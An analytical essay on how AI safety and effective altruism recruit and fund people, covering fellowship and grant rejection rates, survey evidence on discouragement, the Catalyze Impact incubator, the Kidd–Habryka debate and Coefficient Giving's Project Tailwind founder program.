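Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round for research analysts, said in the same discussion that a colleague had heard people say they shouldn't apply in case they wasted an organization's time. He asked such people to apply anyway. Some of his recent hires had said they probably wouldn't have applied without Open Philanthropy's encouragement. Someone else on the forum knew of people who hadn't applied because the jobs looked too competitive, but who did very well once an employer found them.

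These stories show that the movement loses some good people before they apply, but not how many. They are also about modesty and competition. Brendon Wong is the clearest case of someone who held back over a warning, though he said he paused his platform to avoid upsetting one person.

Employers know of the analysts only because somebody looked for them. A person who read about fragile fields, dropped a plan for a policy group and took a job at a bank would not appear in any applicant count.

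### Fewer than three in a hundred

Newcomers to AI safety now usually enter through a fellowship, a program of several weeks or months in which they do research under a mentor. A field-builder who collected the published material on AI safety hiring in April 2026 found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, based on their own count, which was not yet public. Someone who applied to 20 fellowships, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have a 54% chance of getting into none.

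The same review projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete such programs in 2026. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier fellows went on to work in AI safety. If 80% of 2,000 new fellows wanted to do the same, the field would need 1,600 openings in a year, more than the roughly 1,400 people Marcus Abramovitch thought it already employed. Many people who are admitted to a program will therefore face selection again when they apply for jobs.

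The shortage of places is only part of the problem. Many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, and some organizations get hundreds of applications for a general operations job and find almost nobody suitable. One reason is a shortage of mentors, and another may be poor selection. A few programs get thousands of applications per round, so their staff can spend very little time on each and probably reject some good people more or less by chance.

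The review's suggestions for losing fewer of these people require little effort. A program could tell rejected applicants who met its standard that they did, list other programs that are still open, and let another program interview them without a new application. Applicants who get a standard rejection can't tell whether they came 31st for 30 places or last, and those who know they came close have a reason to try again.

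### Months without an answer

Applicants for grants had a similar problem in 2023. The LTFF received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, while its income became less certain. At the end of 2022 it raised its bar for funding, and 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new bar. By summer 2023 it had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that did meet it.

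A forum user asked whether the fund had told these applicants, and said they had just spoken to one who knew nothing about it. Another person then wrote that they had applied at the end of April and emailed twice in the four months since, but had received neither a decision nor a reply. Someone from the fund apologized for the long delay and the missed emails, and said a message explaining the situation should have just arrived.

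The fund's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was a reasonable 29 days, but half of applicants waited longer. Money was also a reason for the hold. The fund's managers had judged these projects good enough to fund, but an applicant who heard nothing could easily have concluded the opposite.

Much less is known about projects that funders refused as too risky. Apart from Sam Hilton's complaint, the main evidence is Adam Gleave's 2020 estimate that caution about harm affected less than 10% of the LTFF's decisions. If that still held in 2022, caution affected fewer than 83 of about 830 applications. The fund made about 250 grants that year, so it must have turned down nearly 600 applications. Even if all the decisions affected by caution were refusals, at least six in seven refusals had other causes. This is a rough figure based on one manager's guess, and caution affected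 a larger share of decisions in policy.

### What people tell surveys

In 2019, the movement's regular member survey covered barriers to involvement and people who had drifted away. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked what had harmed people's involvement.

| Who answered | Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,756 people, 2019 | Top barriers to becoming more involved | "Not enough job opportunities that seemed like a good fit for me" (29%); no close friends in the movement (28%); "Too hard to get an EA job" (23%) |
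| Up to about 350 people whose interest had fallen, 2019 | Why it had fallen, in their own words | Too busy (18%); different priorities among causes (12%); little more to gain (10%) |
| Up to about 420 people who knew someone who had left, 2019 | "Why do you think they lost interest in effective altruism?" | Lack of interest in the ideas (31%); bad experiences with other members (30%); no concrete opportunities (28%) |
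| About 2,200 people in the whole survey, 2020 | "Which factors have had a negative impact on your involvement with EA?" | None of those listed (57.5%); personal contacts (13.2%); 80,000 Hours (9.6%) |

People who wanted to do more most often complained that it was too hard to get an "EA job". That term could mean a job at one of the movement's organizations or any job that does a lot of good, and about half of the people who made this complaint weren't planning to work for one of those organizations.

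Fear of doing harm isn't among the common answers to any of these questions, but some of those answers could reflect it. The 9.6% who named 80,000 Hours might include people frightened by its warnings, people it had refused to advise, and people who had believed what it said about talent gaps. "Bad experiences with other members" could mean a harsh remark about a risky project or a romance that went wrong.

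The surveys also miss many of the most relevant people. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who left because of a bad experience are less likely to respond.

West (2021), in *Retention in EA*, tried to get around this by interviewing about 20 people who knew a lot about why members leave, mostly organizers of local groups. Without prompting, 11 said people left because they couldn't find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned poor cultural fit, disagreement over causes or personal conflict. Seven mentioned a big life event, such as having a child, and five mentioned burnout or poor mental health. These are second-hand impressions. A reader also pointed out that "contribute" could mean many things, and that some people might have left for useful work elsewhere. West wouldn't count those people as having left, but thought some others had quit because they didn't fit a short list of recommended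 careers and wrongly assumed there was no room for them.

*Updates on community health survey results* reports that members' average satisfaction was 6.77 out of 10 in the winter of 2023–24, down from 6.99 just after FTX collapsed. Dissatisfied members complained about the movement's leaders, its scandals and its focus on AI, among other things. Anyone who left a policy project in those years could therefore have had other reasons for leaving.

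Job seekers were unhappier. In *Thank You For Your Time*, a 2024 study of people looking for work in the movement, 89% of survey respondents reported negative feelings such as stress and hopelessness. In interviews, they complained that employers were opaque and gave no feedback, and that organizations seemed to want Western candidates from elite universities. Most people find job hunting stressful, so the 89% would be more informative with a comparison figure from another profession. The complaints are more useful because employers can act on them. *On failing to get EA jobs*, another account from 2024, similarly argues that a program planning to advance 10% of applicants shouldn't first give all of them an hours-long test. Its writer didn't blame the rejections on bad hiring.

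### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

None of these surveys can show what a rejection does to someone, because people who get rejected differ from people who don't. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) addresses this problem using junior American medical researchers who applied between 1990 and 2005 for the main research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), worth $1.3 million over five years on average. Reviewers score each proposal, and the money runs out at a certain score. The paper compares 623 applicants who fell just short of that score with 561 who just cleared it. Before the decision, the two groups were similar on all 11 characteristics checked, including earlier publications and the standing of the applicant's institution, so later differences probably came from the decision itself.

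A near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points, or about one extra departure for every eight near misses. These scientists had already trained for years.

Those who stayed published about as many papers as the narrow winners, but in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners. One explanation is that rejection drives out the weaker scientists. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners with many papers but few highly cited ones until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group still did better, so the setback itself may have made some people work harder or choose better problems.

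The two effects can roughly cancel out. Suppose 80 of every 100 narrow winners stay, compared with 68 of every 100 who just missed, and everyone who stays writes ten papers. At the rates above, the winners produce about 106 highly cited papers and the others about 109. The field loses nothing by this measure, but 12 more people have lost the career they trained for, and the measure doesn't include what they might have written.

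The result is a bad argument for rejecting people on purpose. In a draft of the paper, Wang and colleagues warned against deliberately creating obstacles for junior scientists, because a setback can only strengthen people who survive it. They also couldn't say how far the result holds for people who missed by more than a little.

For AI safety, the study is most informative about capable applicants who are rejected because the money or places run out. The loss could well be larger in AI safety, because NIH applicants usually have a university post to go back to and receive scores and written comments that help them improve their next proposal. Someone who has left a job to try AI safety may have neither. The study provides very little evidence about warnings, since nobody told these scientists that their research might hurt everyone else in the field. A rejected applicant can revise and reapply,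 but it is less obvious what someone should do after being told that their project is dangerous.

### How much the warnings explain

Most of the discouragement that people have reported comes from competition, which appears in the applicants' accounts, the fellowship acceptance rates and the list of barriers in the 2019 survey. Slow replies and missing feedback seem to be the next most important cause, mostly because they make a rejection more painful or confusing. People rarely mention warnings about harm, apart from Hilton's complaint and a few stories about particular projects.

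This evidence supports the defenders of caution less than it appears to. Most of it comes from people who wanted a job, such as operations manager, and they aren't warned about the unilateralist's curse. The warnings are for people who want to start something risky. There are far fewer of these people, so even if half of them had given up, they would barely show up in a survey of 2,000 members.

The warnings may also increase competition for jobs. Suppose ten people follow 80,000 Hours' advice to work at an established organization first, instead of founding groups that would each have hired four others. All 50 may now be applying to existing organizations. If a survey asked what was holding them back, the 40 potential hires, who never heard the warning, would truthfully say there weren't enough jobs, and the ten would-be founders might well say the same. How often this happens depends on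 how many such groups would have found funding, and in 2023 Ajeya Cotra warned founders not to count on funding.

The warnings probably put off few people directly, but their indirect effect is unknown. Even a few could matter a great deal if one of them would have founded an unusually good organization.

### A study that could separate the causes

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a warning, but a fellowship with thousands of applicants could measure it fairly cheaply. It could ask rejected applicants to describe in a paragraph any project they have in mind. Assessors would rate each project for promise and for possible harm. The fellowship would then send everyone the same guide to starting a project, adding the usual advice about downside risk to a random half of the copies. Two years later, it would ask both groups whether they had started the project, applied for money, taken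 a job in the field or left it.

Because the warning would be assigned at random, both groups would face the same competition and slow funders, and any lasting difference between them would come from the warning. The earlier ratings would show whether the warning had stopped mainly the harmful projects or the promising ones as well, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The study would need a lot of people. If 20% of the unwarned group started their projects and the warning cut this to 10%, about 200 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a drop to 15% would take about 900 in each. The fellowship would also have to leave out anyone whose project looked seriously dangerous and warn them straight away, so the results would apply only to ordinary projects. The dispute is about those projects, since hardly anyone objects to warning a person who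 plans to publish instructions for making a virus.

A funder could run a similar test on feedback by giving a random half of its rejected applicants two sentences of explanation and counting how many in each half apply again. At ten minutes each, 200 explanations would take about 33 hours.

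## How new AI safety organizations came to be recruited and funded after 2023

Funders who worried about harmful projects also wanted more good ones. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave Jade Leung $180,000, and later another $500,000, to find ways to help longtermists start organizations. From April 2020 to May 2021 she ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project with Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan, who later joined the LTFF.

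More than 250 current or aspiring founders answered the project's survey, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both longtermism and entrepreneurship. That fall, ten people joined a part-time fellowship and spent ten weeks developing ideas with a coach. One dropped out, and the others formed seven groups that could each pitch for up to $100,000. The judges, who included Claire Zabel and Jonas Vollmer, made offers to three of the groups. Only Josh Jacobson accepted, taking $53,000 for six months of research on subjects such as air quality and preparing for nuclear war. The fellowship cost about $80,000 to run.

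The staff also tried starting from ideas. They picked 15, looked for a respected adviser for each, and approached 50 possible founders. About a quarter applied, which was encouraging, but only one adviser got as far as assessing candidates. Some advisers lost enthusiasm when they had to discuss details, and other ideas needed more research before anyone could build an organization around them. The project closed soon afterward. One of its leaders had taken another job, a second was going to graduate school, and the third didn't want to run it alone. They might have stayed if the work had looked more promising.

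The three still thought that longtermists needed incubators, programs that help founders find partners, advice and first funding. But they didn't want a longtermist copy of Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley startup program. They argued that a startup investor can lose no more than the investment, while a longtermist project could do as much harm as good, or more. They had found that funders preferred to give risky projects short grants and check on them often.

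One reader thought this concern was real but overblown, pointing out that most founders of the movement's best-known organizations hadn't founded anything before, so an incubator that insisted on experience might have turned them away. Vollmer, who had warned about accidental harm in 2018, mostly agreed. With some exceptions, he now cared more about being able to shut down a harmful project than about preventing all damage beforehand, and he thought founders were more likely to listen to someone who had given them money and advice. If he is right, an incubator can reduce downside risk, provided that its staff notice the harm and are willing to tell founders to stop, even founders they like.

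### Catalyze Impact's first cohort

Catalyze Impact planned its incubator for 2024 because it believed AI safety had too few organizations. It copied the general approach of Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, and invited engineers, researchers, generalists and entrepreneurs to express interest.

Participants would first spend a month online, learning skills from experts and getting to know each other, and then two months together in London. There, an engineer who can test AI systems but has never managed a budget might team up with someone who has run a company. They could find out whether they worked well together before either relied on the other for a living. Mentors would advise participants throughout. After London, Catalyze would continue coaching them individually and help them raise money.

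The pilot ran in the winter of 2024–25, with eleven organizations. Catalyze Impact had a network of donors ready to consider them, and several soon got their first money. Eight of the eleven were looking for these sums:

| Organization | Plan | Named founders | Legal form | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Test safeguards against AI systems that try to evade them | 2 | Probably nonprofit | $400,000 |
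| Jacques Thibodeau's company, then unnamed | Automate AI safety research | 1 | Public benefit corporation | $400,000 |
| TamperSec | Detect physical tampering with AI hardware | 1 | Company | Up to $2M |
| More Light | Protect insiders who speak up about AI labs | 1 | Nonprofit | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | Automate AI safety research | 1 | Probably nonprofit | $100,000 |
| Luthien | Make AI control methods ready for everyday use | 1 | Nonprofit | $500,000 |
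| Live Theory | Develop research methods that adapt to their context | 1 | Nonprofit at first | $100,000–$500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Study how AI agents behave over days or weeks | 1 | Probably nonprofit | $50,000–$200,000 |

Seven of these eight had only one named founder, although finding a co-founder was one of the main reasons to attend. The matching seems to have worked less well than planned, though some people may have preferred to work alone, and Thibodeau was still raising money for three technical co-founders.

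TamperSec has the clearest later record. By November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS had listed it among venture-backed AI security startups in *AI safety undervalues founders*. Catalyze was not solely responsible for this, because TamperSec's founder had been working on it full-time since September 2024 and also had help from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two other programs. Luthien had a seed grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. First funding shows that a donor liked the plan, but not that it reduced any risk. Measuring what the incubator added would require comparing these founders with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

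Some of the plans carried the risks that earlier funders worried about. Thibodeau and Lyra Research both wanted to automate safety research, and similar tools could automate research that makes AI more capable. Thibodeau planned to share some of his tools only with vetted researchers, partly for this reason and partly to keep an advantage over competitors. More Light wanted to use legal pressure to reform AI labs. If it handled a case badly, it could harm both an insider who had trusted it and the next group that offered to help.

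### Donors and investors

Other incubators differ mainly in who is expected to fund the organization afterward. Seldon Lab works with AI security startups, which can raise money from investors because they hope to sell products. Halcyon Futures supports both nonprofits and companies. Kidd credits it with helping to launch Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. The Constellation incubator is connected to one of the shared offices where grantmakers spend time, so its founders can meet donors informally.

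Investors can fund an organization that every grantmaker has turned down, and revenue may keep it going after grants end. But investors also want it to sell something. The biggest customers for AI safety tools are likely to be the AI labs, which will pay most for tools that improve their products. A nonprofit that depends on one donor faces similar pressure to do what its funder wants, though a donor who wants to reduce AI risk shares the founder's goal.

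### Kidd's argument and Habryka's reply

Kidd argues in his essay that AI safety gives researchers more prestige, pay and access to influential people than it gives founders, so talented people sensibly choose research. The people most worried about AI also tend to be skeptical and averse to risk, which helps them find flaws in an argument but doesn't help them persuade investors or launch a product. He blames 80,000 Hours for mostly interviewing founders who were also researchers, and mentions an influential 2022 memo that warned against turning AI safety into a mass movement. He admits that he has less evidence than he would like and, as a founder himself, an obvious conflict of interest.

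Kidd wanted the field to grow between 10 and 100 times in eight years. He estimated that the number of researchers was growing by 25% a year, which would multiply it by about six in that time. Growing tenfold would take 33% a year, which isn't much faster. Growing a hundredfold would take about 78% a year, and existing organizations probably couldn't hire that fast. His case for many more founders is therefore much stronger for the upper target, but he gave no separate argument for that target.

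He didn't really understand the worry that fast growth would dilute the field. He thought grantmakers and training programs could just keep their standards high if outreach attracted unsuitable people. Oliver Habryka replied that they couldn't, because people who feel entitled to a place in the field will learn to look like those who are accepted, making every signal that assessors use less reliable.

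A bigger applicant pool makes selection harder even if nobody games the tests. Suppose a program has 100 suitable applicants and 100 unsuitable ones, and its tests pass 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. It admits 100 people, of whom 10 are unsuitable. If outreach brings in another 1,000 unsuitable applicants, the same tests pass 100 of them, and the program admits 90 suitable people and 110 unsuitable ones. Its acceptance rate falls from 50% to 17%, so it looks far more selective even though more than half of the people it admits are unsuitable.

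Kidd's evidence included MATS's acceptance rate, which fell from 33% in the summer of 2022 to 4.3% in the summer of 2025. Habryka answered that his theory also predicted a falling rate. He thought the typical MATS participant had become worse, and claimed that half of participants could no longer really explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd said that was incorrect. Mentors' ratings, test scores and job placements had all improved, which was better evidence than the acceptance rate, and he thought Habryka was noticing a shift from theory toward experiments. Both could be right if MATS had become better at finding skilled engineers and worse at finding people who think about the whole problem. The engineers may be good employees, but Habryka's concern is more serious if they start organizations, because a founder has to decide which problem the organization works on.

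Habryka also favored more organizations, if their founders had good judgment about AI strategy and had shown it in public writing or under a mentor. He expected that encouraging people in general to start organizations would lead to more companies that sell training tasks to AI labs. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. On those numbers, each company would have to do about 75 times as much harm as the average safety organization does good to cancel out the good done by the 150.

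That margin depends on whom you count. One reply to Kidd named the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind as the central examples of AI safety founders. If you think those companies made AI more dangerous, any one of them could outweigh 150 small organizations. Kidd left them off his list of successful safety founders, but leaving them off the list of harmful ones too removes the cases most likely to decide the question. The organizations are also young, so their failures so far aren't much evidence of how many to expect. Habryka noted that selling training tasks had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more companies doing so would appear within two years.

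### Coefficient Giving looks for founders

Kidd had asked large funders to explicitly invite new organizations and give examples of what they wanted people to start. Coefficient Giving was already moving in that direction, and in late 2025 it advertised for a recruiter whose main job would be to find founders. Luke Muehlhauser's team explained that most activities that could make advanced AI go better had no significant project working on them, mainly because nobody promising had applied.

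The team's alternative, which it called "active grantmaking", was the search for founders that Muehlhauser described again in 2026. Once a founder agrees to take the money, the plan changes to suit the founder's strengths and opinions. This resembles the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's attempt to match founders with ideas, but it has the large advantage that the person who wants the organization to exist can now pay for it.

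Some of the gaps were technical, such as software that would make a model harder to steal or equipment for verifying an international AI treaty. Others were in policy, including advocacy in important countries that the field had neglected. 80,000 Hours' reasoning implies that such advocacy would need unusual care, because the first group to meet a country's officials may shape how they see the subject for years. Coefficient Giving had apparently decided that leaving those countries alone would be worse than risking a bad first impression.

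Coefficient Giving's spending rose at the same time. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Much of this money went to people already established in the field. Geoffrey Irving, an experienced alignment researcher, leads Resolution, a new organization that got $160 million. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which Marius Hobbhahn had mentioned as an earlier disappointment to funders. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double their support over the previous four years. Three former Epoch employees had founded Mechanize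 the year before, so Coefficient Giving must have thought Epoch's work was worth the risk that others would do something similar.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a public call for founders. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists grants of $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months. Teams that are ready to launch can ask for $2 million to $20 million, and the largest grants could exceed $200 million. Applicants for the smallest grants don't need a legal entity. Founders may pay themselves properly, which addresses one of the personal risks Edo Arad described in 2020.

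In 2023, Ajeya Cotra warned that new organizations faced a higher bar. Coefficient Giving now considers it part of its job to help create organizations that it thinks should exist. It still expects to refuse many good proposals because it wants to concentrate on its most important bets. A founder who is refused may therefore learn only that the project was a lower priority than someone else's.

### Whether talent or money is short

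Coefficient Giving says talent is the most important constraint on its founders' impact, and leaders in the field seem to agree. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered a survey and agreed to make their answers public. The organizers reported a broad consensus that AI safety lacked talent more than funding.

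This consensus came from memos that attendees had written, not from a survey question, so there is no count of how many agreed. The organizers also chose the attendees, and Jan Kulveit objected that they had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas and then given them memos promoting some of those ideas. The organizers replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos most people saw, and that many attendees had formed their opinions earlier. Even so, leaders of well-funded organizations are the people most likely to notice a shortage of staff, and founders who had willing colleagues but no grant probably weren't at the meeting.

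Mowshowitz saw a shortage of money, rather than of good applicants, at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He had struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but there were plenty by 2024 and even more by 2025, when many of the organizations had outgrown what the fund could afford. The two accounts are compatible because Coefficient Giving committed about ten times as much to AI safety in 2025 as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away. The smaller fund could run out of money for good applicants while Coefficient Giving was still looking for someone to work on treaty verification.

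Funders and applicants may also disagree about what a good applicant is. Suppose 100 teams could each use $500,000 well, but only five could use $20 million well. A funder that wants to give out $50 million in grants of $500,000 can fund all 100. A funder that wants to make ten grants of $20 million will find only five suitable teams and complain of a talent shortage, while the other 95 complain that they can't get money. By Manifund's count, Coefficient Giving published 226 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. It makes many smaller grants too, but its staff have limited time, and a $20 million grant doesn't take a hundred times as long to investigate as a $200,000 one.

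### What happened to the caution

Coefficient Giving doesn't warn Tailwind applicants that a well-meant project could make things worse. In its answer to who shouldn't launch something new, it mentions people who can't commit considerable time over several years and projects that would do better inside an existing organization. It automatically removes proposals that aren't directly about catastrophic risks from AI or that its systems classify as AI-written, but neither filter tests whether a project could do serious harm.

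Tailwind strongly recommends that founders talk to anyone already working on the problem, so that they can find out whether to join forces. 80,000 Hours gives the same advice, but mainly so that founders can find out whether informed people expect serious harm. Tailwind applicants might also hear about a danger in these conversations, but nobody has asked them to stop if a significant minority objects.

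The remaining judgment about harm falls mostly to grantmakers. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. He wants to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The project is unlikely to anger a government, and if it doesn't attract mathematicians, the main loss is the money. A new lobbying group would need a longer investigation because it could do more harm.

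Removing an approver can be sensible. With the invented figures used earlier for the LTFF's outside experts, requiring one independent approver instead of two lets through six more sound projects for each additional harmful one. That would still be a bad trade in a field where a single mistake can end access to an entire ministry.

In active grantmaking, a grantmaker may spend months designing an organization and persuading a founder to leave a good job. She then knows far more about the project's possible dangers than a manager who has an afternoon to read an application, but she also has far more reason to hope there are none. If the only other approver relies on her description of the project, the second approval adds little. A reviewer who had no part in finding the founder could help, especially if the reviewer's only task was to look for ways the project might hurt other people.

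Small first grants still provide some protection, since Coefficient Giving can decline to renew them. But founders can apply for the next stage within three months if the work is going well, so a founder could get $500,000 in January and ask for $5 million in April. By then Coefficient Giving would know whether the team can hire and meet deadlines, but probably not whether the team's meetings with officials had led them to see AI safety as a nuisance.

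Grantmakers may ask founders more questions in private than the published rules suggest, and an experienced grantmaker would normally ask how a plan could go wrong. Caution has therefore moved from advice that every newcomer could read to the judgment of the few people who choose founders. This clearly benefits the anxious beginners whom Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel worried about, because they no longer see a warning when they start. But it also makes mistaken judgments harder to challenge, because Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every applicant.

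People also disagree about which groups now pose the risk. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that employees of AI companies will soon have fortunes to spend on American politics but only a handful of Washington advocacy groups to give them to. He argues that these groups think alike and have strong incentives to protect their position. If they suddenly spend enormous sums, they could provoke opponents and make politicians avoid the subject. He wants donors to support a wider range of organizations. Funders in 2022 feared that a new policy group could harm the work of established ones, whereas Leicht sees the established groups as the risk and new groups as part of the solution.

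Leicht's argument works only if the new groups differ from one another. Ten groups that take the same money to make the same case to the same politicians would provoke much the same reaction as one big group. The leaders surveyed in February were evidently willing to risk that reaction, because advocacy and policy were among the areas where they most wanted additional resources. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

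### Who gets to be a founder

Tailwind is more open than the personal networks through which funders found many of their earlier grantees. Anyone can apply, including people outside the United States, and Coefficient Giving is interested in applicants with experience in hardware, auditing, security or running companies. Applicants can propose their own ideas and do not need to have spent years in the effective altruism movement.

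Besides an open call for applications, Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* announces talent scouts, a reward for successful referrals, more direct outreach, and pitch days with other organizations. A scout can find a talented engineer who has never heard of the movement, but people mostly refer those they know. Unknown applicants will therefore compete with people whom scouts have already praised to the staff, and the staff have said they may close the call if too many people apply.

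The most obvious outsiders to benefit are people at AI companies. Coefficient Giving thinks many of them could do more good by starting their own projects. Sampura Research, a nonprofit started by former Google researchers, shows how quickly such people can raise money. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that it had raised $6.5 million and had promises of another $4.2 million. Its founders, who are not obscure but come from outside the older circle of grantees, want to combine human and AI reviewers to catch dangerous behavior in models.

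Tailwind's smallest grant is nearly five times the LTFF's average, so a beginner who wants $25,000 for a first project still has to look elsewhere. They may get help from BlueDot Impact or an incubator, then apply to Tailwind once they have something to show. This could work quite well, but only if the people choosing applicants at the first stage don't all prefer the same sort of applicant as those at the second.

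### Why funders changed their minds

Coefficient Giving cites two reasons for hurrying. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking has come to expect powerful AI sooner, because of rapid technical progress, AI systems that write software, and AI companies' revenue. Coefficient Giving also expects many new donations and wants organizations to be ready to use them well.

Stan reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, thought AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The projection covers all causes, and only some of the money would go to AI safety.

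Short AI timelines and an expected increase in funding favor somewhat different grants, and Coefficient Giving has made both kinds. If powerful AI is three years away and a new organization needs 18 months to hire people and learn its job, it will be useful for only half of that time. A funder worried about this should mostly expand groups that already work, such as Redwood. If the funder expects much more money to arrive in two or three years, it should also create new groups that can use it.

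The expected money must explain at least part of the change, because Coefficient Giving is doing something very similar in global health, where shorter AI timelines matter much less. Its *Request for Proposals* offers $200,000 to $10 million to people with ideas for new health and wellbeing funds, and $10 million to more than $50 million to funds that are ready to grow. Coefficient Giving wants each fund to be able to spend at least $100 million effectively within several years. It describes its increased giving in this area as a temporary surge, while in AI safety it aims to keep growing as long as it finds good opportunities. AI timelines probably explain part of that difference.

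Growing public concern is a weaker explanation for the funding. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that 64% of American voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. Shor also found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. That one-week rise came in September 2026, after Coefficient Giving had committed its $352 million in August. But concern had been growing for longer, and Kidd had already mentioned opinion polls in 2025, so public concern may have encouraged founders and made policy work look less hopeless.

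Catalyze, one of the first incubators, was planning its program for early 2024, when the LTFF had recently raised its bar for grants because it was short of money and Cotra was warning founders not to expect a grant. Its founders were responding to the same complaint as Hobbhahn, that the field had more capable people than places for them. New fortunes and the September polls therefore can't explain the first incubators. The large funders arrived later, with far more money and their own ideas about which organizations should exist.

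As Stan pointed out, independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly relies on money that rises and falls with those companies' share prices. A founder who gets two years of funding in late 2026 will need more in late 2028. If share sales raise less than expected, hundreds of new organizations may compete for renewals from much the same donors as before.
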